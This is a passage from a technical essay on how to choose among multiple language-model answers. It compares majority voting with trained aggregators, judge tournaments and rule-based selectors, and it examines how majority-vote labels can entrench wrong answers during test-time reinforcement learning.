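When trained without easy sets, where the majority answer is correct, the aggregator did worse than majority vote on two of the four contests. Every majority answer in its training data was wrong, so training never rewarded it for keeping one. Adding five easy sets for every 100 hard ones raised accuracy by 2.6 to 5.5 points. Using all the easy sets removed most of that gain, probably because the model could then earn most of its reward by copying the majority answer.

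The training mix therefore works like a soft guard. But the majority answer is wrong in two-thirds of the sets in the chosen mix, so the aggregator may be too willing to override on benchmarks where majorities are nearly always right. Zhao and colleagues didn't test that case. In all 12 of their comparisons between the aggregator and the vote, which used three sources of solutions on each contest, the majority answer was wrong at least 18% of the time. The aggregator won every comparison, by 0.8 to 11.9 points. Its two smallest gains, 0.8 and 1.0 points, came on the AIME contests with solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, where the majority answer was right about 80% of the time. Each contest has only 30 problems, so both gains are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem contributes.

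The aggregator gained most when the majority answer had few of the eight votes, which is when a right answer is most likely to be in the minority. When the majority answer had many votes, the aggregator did about as well as the vote. A margin gate would therefore probably reduce its accuracy only slightly.

A support floor could hurt the aggregator more, because it sometimes returns an answer that no sample gave. On one geometry problem, all the solutions it received were wrong, with answers such as 15, 28 and 508. It checked them, combined the useful parts and correctly answered 510. On HMMT 2024, with solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without extended reasoning, the aggregator was right 17.0% of the time, although only 16.1% of the sets contained a right answer. A floor of even one vote would block all such answers.

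RISC, the five-feature reranker from Marina and colleagues, has no hard guard either, but it can weight an answer's support differently depending on the other features. On HotpotQA, it learned to lower a popular answer's score when the solutions that reached it shared little reasoning, which a fixed support floor cannot do.

One question from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, shows why the other features matter. When asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, Llama-3.1-8B answered Stephen King 47 times out of 99 and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, 42 times. The King answer was also closer in meaning to the centre of all the answers. Two of the five features therefore favoured the wrong author, and the reranker would need the other three to correct the mistake.

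Across PopQA, the reranker with 18 samples was more accurate than voting with 99. With 99 samples each, the reranker's relative gain was 6.8%, which is roughly two percentage points because voting was right on only about a third of the questions. The gains also depended on suitable training data. Rerankers trained on factual questions did much worse on MATH-500, and results on PopQA fell when the samples came from another model, Olmo-3-7B. Marina and colleagues attribute that fall to a shortage of training questions with both right and wrong answers among the samples.

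### Gains without a ledger

Neither paper reports recoveries or degradations. AggLM's gain of 4.1 points on AIME 2025 is the difference between the two, so it could come from a few recoveries and almost no degradations, or from many of both. The majority answer was right 45.9% of the time, and 61.4% of the sets contained a right answer. If the aggregator only chose among the answers it was given, recoveries could have added at most 15.5 points and degradations could have removed at most 11.4.

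| | Fewest possible degradations | Most possible degradations |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 4.1 points | 15.5 points |
| Degradations | 0 points | 11.4 points |
| Change in accuracy | +4.1 points | +4.1 points |
| Recovery rate | 7.6% | 28.6% |
| Degradation rate | 0% | 24.8% |
| Change if each degradation counts twice | +4.1 points | −7.3 points |

On a benchmark where the majority answer is wrong 5% of the time, the rates in the first column would raise accuracy by 0.4 points, while those in the second would lower it by 22 points. The real rates could change with the benchmark, and the published accuracy cannot narrow the range.

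It also can't show whether a guard would block more degradations than recoveries. Zhao and colleagues found that the aggregator roughly matches the vote on large majorities. This could mean that it rarely overrides them, or that it often does but loses as many correct answers as it recovers. Marina and colleagues' results leave the same question open. Both papers support the claim that a trained selector without a hard guard can beat voting, but neither shows that the same selector would do worse with one.

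### Right answers that rarely match

Support guards are based on the assumption that an answer's vote count indicates whether it is right. In some tasks the count is a weak indicator, because even correct samples differ from one another.

In *GRACE*, Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions about a data table by writing and running Python code. Four agents, all using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each produced a result. A judge then compared the results in pairs, listing the defects in both before naming a winner. A final judge could choose one of the two finalists or reject both and order another attempt.

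The test used 246 questions, and retries brought the number of decisions to 263. Picariello and colleagues applied three selection methods to the same candidates.

| Method | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% |
| Majority vote | 63.1% |
| Tournament and final judge | 66.9% |
| Perfect selector | 77.6% |

The tournament beat the vote by 3.8 points, or ten decisions (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3 points). The vote was barely better than chance because no two candidates agreed in 63.9% of decisions.

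Different support guards have opposite effects on a pool of four candidates with one vote each. A floor of two votes blocks every override. A 20% floor allows them all because each candidate has 25% of the votes, and any margin gate allows them because the margin is zero. A guard that blocks overrides here only keeps the answer that won the tie-break.

But the candidates may have agreed more often than the vote count shows. On average, 2.3 of the 3.7 usable candidates in a pool were right, and each question had a single right answer. Picariello and colleagues counted two results as the same only if the tables matched in type, shape, columns and preview, so two right tables with different column names would have split the vote. Comparing only the requested values might have made the majority vote a much stronger baseline for the tournament. It would also avoid the extra judge calls that the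 tournament needs.

Picariello and colleagues report that the whole system, with two agents and up to four retries, fixed 79 answers and broke one compared with a single attempt. Because the baseline was a single attempt, these counts don't show how often the tournament replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. The final judge rejected only six of the 59 pools in which every candidate was wrong.

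Better matching cannot solve the problem when a question has several right answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect. To estimate the effect of X on Y from observed data, an analyst has to adjust for their common causes, and often several sets of variables will do. In one example, U affects both X and Y, P affects only Y, and X affects Y through M. Adjusting for either U alone or U and P together is right, but adjusting for M is wrong because M carries the effect being measured.

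| Answer | Solutions | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| M | 3 | no |
| U | 2 | yes |
| U and P | 2 | yes |
| No adjustment | 1 | no |

Half of the eight solutions are right, but the majority answer is wrong. Suppose more generally that a sample is right with probability ρ, that this probability is divided equally among m right answers, and that all the wrong samples give one answer. A large vote then settles on the wrong answer if

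ρ/m < 1 − ρ, which means m > ρ/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.6 and four right answers, each right answer has a probability of 15% and the wrong one has 40%. A vote over enough samples will almost always pick the wrong answer, even though each sample is more likely to be right than wrong. Voting usually helps because errors are spread over many answers, but here the correct samples are split among four answers while the wrong ones all agree.

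Vaidya and colleagues' selector, CALVER, ignores the votes. It prompts the model to write each solution in a fixed format, then runs six checks on each one, including whether the proposed variables satisfy the formal rules of causal inference. It returns the solution that passes the most checks. The table compares CALVER with other selectors on 1,111 pools of up to eight solutions from open models.

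| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CALVER without the check on causal validity | 23.5% |
| Language-model judge | 27.4% |
| Reward model | 30.5% |
| Majority answer | 30.9% |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| Perfect selector | 51.8% |

The gain came from the causal check, since without it the format checks did worse than the vote. Neither the judge nor the reward model beat the vote, so removing the guard would not have helped either one.

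Vaidya and colleagues also publish the counts that Zhao and Marina leave out. In the 576 pools with at least one right answer, CALVER made 197 recoveries and 54 degradations, so it would remain worthwhile even if a degradation did 3.6 times as much harm as a recovery did good. A wrong answer had the most votes in 226 of these pools, and CALVER selected a right answer in about 155 of those.

A support floor would have blocked many of these recoveries. In one pool of six scored solutions, three were right but gave different answers, while two gave the same wrong answer. Each right answer had only one vote (17%), so a floor of either two votes or 20% would have blocked all three. Partial matching, which chooses the set of variables that overlaps most with the others, beat exact voting for six of eight models, but never by more than three points.

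CALVER had an advantage in the main test because the same formal rule determined both its choice and the grade, much as the software tests did in Shu's study of pivotal votes. In other tests, the model had to work out the causal structure from a written description, and CALVER saw only the model's version, while grading used the true one. CALVER still beat the vote by 14 to 24 points on well-known causal networks described in three styles.

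The gain was much smaller on questions with fewer right answers. For one of the models, CALVER raised accuracy from 44.4% to 75.6% on questions about which variables separate two others, but only from 49.1% to 50.9% on questions that asked for a loop in the diagram. CALVER also replaced at least 17% of the right majority answers in the 576 pools with wrong ones, far too many for a benchmark where the majority answer is right 95% of the time. The case for removing the floor therefore applies to questions with many right answers, not to those with one.

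### Large majorities that are wrong

A margin gate is useful only if large majorities are more reliable than small ones. This condition can fail when all the samples depend on the same faulty source. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculates the consequences for nine voters choosing between two verdicts.

In ordinary cases, each of the nine voters is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10% of cases, the voters share a failure, such as reading the same inaccurate document, and each is wrong 90% of the time. A verifier can replace the majority's verdict with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time in both kinds of case.

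All nine voters agree on the right verdict in 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, of ordinary cases. They agree on the wrong one in 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, of shared failures. Since ordinary cases are nine times as common, right unanimous votes make up 12.1% of all cases and wrong ones 3.9%. The share of unanimous votes that are wrong is therefore

3.9 / (12.1 + 3.9) ≈ 24%.

The same calculation for the other splits gives the following table.

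| Vote | Share of all cases | Majority wrong | Errors removed per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 16.0% | 24.3% | 22.3 |
| 8 to 1 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 10.5 |
| 7 to 2 | 28.9% | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| 6 to 3 | 16.5% | 4.2% | 2.2 |
| 5 to 4 | 7.5% | 20.8% | 18.8 |

Moderate majorities are the most reliable. A 5-to-4 vote is often wrong because the voters are divided. A 9-to-0 vote is also often wrong, because when so many voters make the same mistake, the most likely reason is a shared failure.

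Krishnamaneni compares three ways of checking the same share of cases, 24.1%. With no checks, the error rate is 11.75%.

| Cases checked | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 5-to-4 and 6-to-3 votes | 9.98% |
| Random cases | 9.41% |
| Cases with the greatest expected benefit | 6.73% |

The first rule, a margin gate, does worse than random checking because more than two-thirds of its checks go to 6-to-3 votes, the most reliable group. Ranking by expected benefit checks all the unanimous votes, then all the 5-to-4 votes, and uses the few remaining checks on 8-to-1 votes.

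A slightly milder failure reverses this result. If voters are wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure, only 10% of unanimous votes are wrong, compared with 26% of 5-to-4 votes. The margin gate is then the best rule, with an error rate of 7.93% against 9.06% for random checks. An operator would rarely know in advance whether the figure is 80% or 90%, so they cannot tell which rule to use from the vote counts alone.

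The verifier also has to avoid the shared failure. If it relies on the same inaccurate document and is always wrong in these cases, it is wrong on 25.8% of the unanimous votes in the 90% model, slightly more often than the majority. Checking close votes still helps, because few of them come from shared failures. In the 80% model, checking only the 5-to-4 votes with such a verifier lowers the error rate from 11.57% to 10.39%, while checking every case raises it to 11.80%. A strict gate is therefore better for a selector that shares the voters' mistakes.

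These results come from chosen probabilities, not from real models, and they cover only votes between two verdicts. When a question has many possible answers and every answer in the pool is the same wrong one, the selector has no alternative to choose, so relaxing the guard does nothing. The system would need a new answer, ideally from a different model or source.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) found that on AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's majority answers were mostly right when its samples agreed strongly and unreliable when they did not, which supports a margin gate. But in the study of Colombian law, models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option, so their agreement was a much weaker sign of a right answer.

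### Majority answers as training labels

A wrong majority answer does more damage when a model learns from it. *TTRL* introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without known answers. The model samples many solutions to each question, and the majority answer becomes the label. Training rewards solutions that match the label, making similar solutions more likely in the next round.

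In the ticket example, the label would be 40. The 11 samples that answered 40 would be wrongly rewarded, and the seven that answered 38.40 would wrongly receive nothing. The other six would correctly receive nothing. *TRUER* (2026) calls this last effect a "lucky hit", and it partly explains why training on imperfect labels can still work. If the wrong answers were more scattered, a larger share of the rewards would be correct even with the wrong label.

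After the update, 40 is more common and 38.40 is rarer, so the next vote is more likely to choose 40. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities are much more common on harder benchmarks. A selector that wrongly keeps 40 gets one question wrong but leaves 38.40 in the pool. Training on 40 can push 38.40 below any support floor and eventually out of the pool, and then no selector can recover it.

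Larger pools make wrong labels more consistent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for questions with two possible answers. If a sample is right with probability ½ − γ, the majority of m samples is wrong with probability at least

1 − e^(−2mγ²).

When each sample has a 35% chance of being right, γ is 0.15, and a majority vote of 63 samples gives the wrong label at least 94% of the time.

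Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through this kind of training in three open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They report that 44.5% of the problems were already solvable and stayed so, 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, and 21.6% were "Degraded". Here "Degraded" means that the share of correct samples for a problem fell during training, and doesn't refer to overrides. The degradation was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, where 53.8% of MATH-500 problems degraded, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

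These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy results. The degraded problems for Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 63 percentage points, which should have lowered its overall accuracy by about 34 points. Only the newly solved problems improved, and there were far too few of them to compensate. Yet the paper reports a rise in accuracy from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different samples, but the discrepancy makes the study better evidence that wrong labels can become entrenched than of how often this happens.

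Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, monitors how often each problem's majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It has three parts:

- It reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It skips many of the updates on problems whose majority answer used to change but now has a large, stable lead.

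The second part is a support floor that protects minority answers. In the ticket pool it would require six votes, so 38.40 would earn a small reward and 48 would not. But it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so 48 would earn the same reward with two more votes. The third part does the opposite of a margin gate and treats a large lead as suspicious if the answer was once contested.

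The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Majority labels only | With rewards for minority answers | Full TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

Rewarding minority answers produced more than half of the gain for each model. The full method's largest improvement was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, but that is fewer than three of the 30 problems. Lin and colleagues say the settings need adjusting for each dataset and the method works best when the model starts out right 30% to 70% of the time. Below that range, there may be no right minority answer to protect.

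*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for accepting labels, rewarding the majority answer only when the samples agree strongly. This removes many unreliable labels but would keep a wrong answer that nearly all the samples share. A system that both answers questions and learns from them may need separate rules for returning an answer and for using it as a label, because a narrow majority may be the best available answer and still be too uncertain to learn from.

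### When to loosen or tighten a guard

The strongest reason to loosen a guard is evidence from outside the model that produced the samples, such as running a program, applying a formal rule or consulting another source. A selector with this evidence can be right when the samples share a mistake, so its overrides of large majorities may be worth allowing. A judge that shares the model's training or documents needs a stricter gate. *TRUER* similarly warns that, for training labels, signals that share a model's reasoning errors may not be enough to reject wrong majorities or recover right minorities.

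The effect of a support floor also depends on the form of the answers. If right answers to the same question can differ, the floor may block most of them, and an operator should first try to improve the matching rule, then lower or remove the floor. A low floor blocks fewer right answers when each question has one short answer, because a right answer is then more likely to collect several votes. A system that writes new answers needs an exception to the floor, perhaps with a separate check on the working, because its best answers may have no votes.

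A guard should be stricter where the majority answer is usually right or where a degradation would do more harm. Results like those for AggLM and RISC justify testing a selector without a hard guard, but the test has to count degradations on questions like those the system will face.

Krishnamaneni recommends labelling cases across the whole range of vote margins and measuring the error rates of both the majority and the verifier. This matters most for near-unanimous votes, which an operator might otherwise never check. A small sample can reveal a serious problem. If 24% of unanimous answers were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. If a larger sample contained no errors, the operator would have much less reason to open the gate for large majorities.
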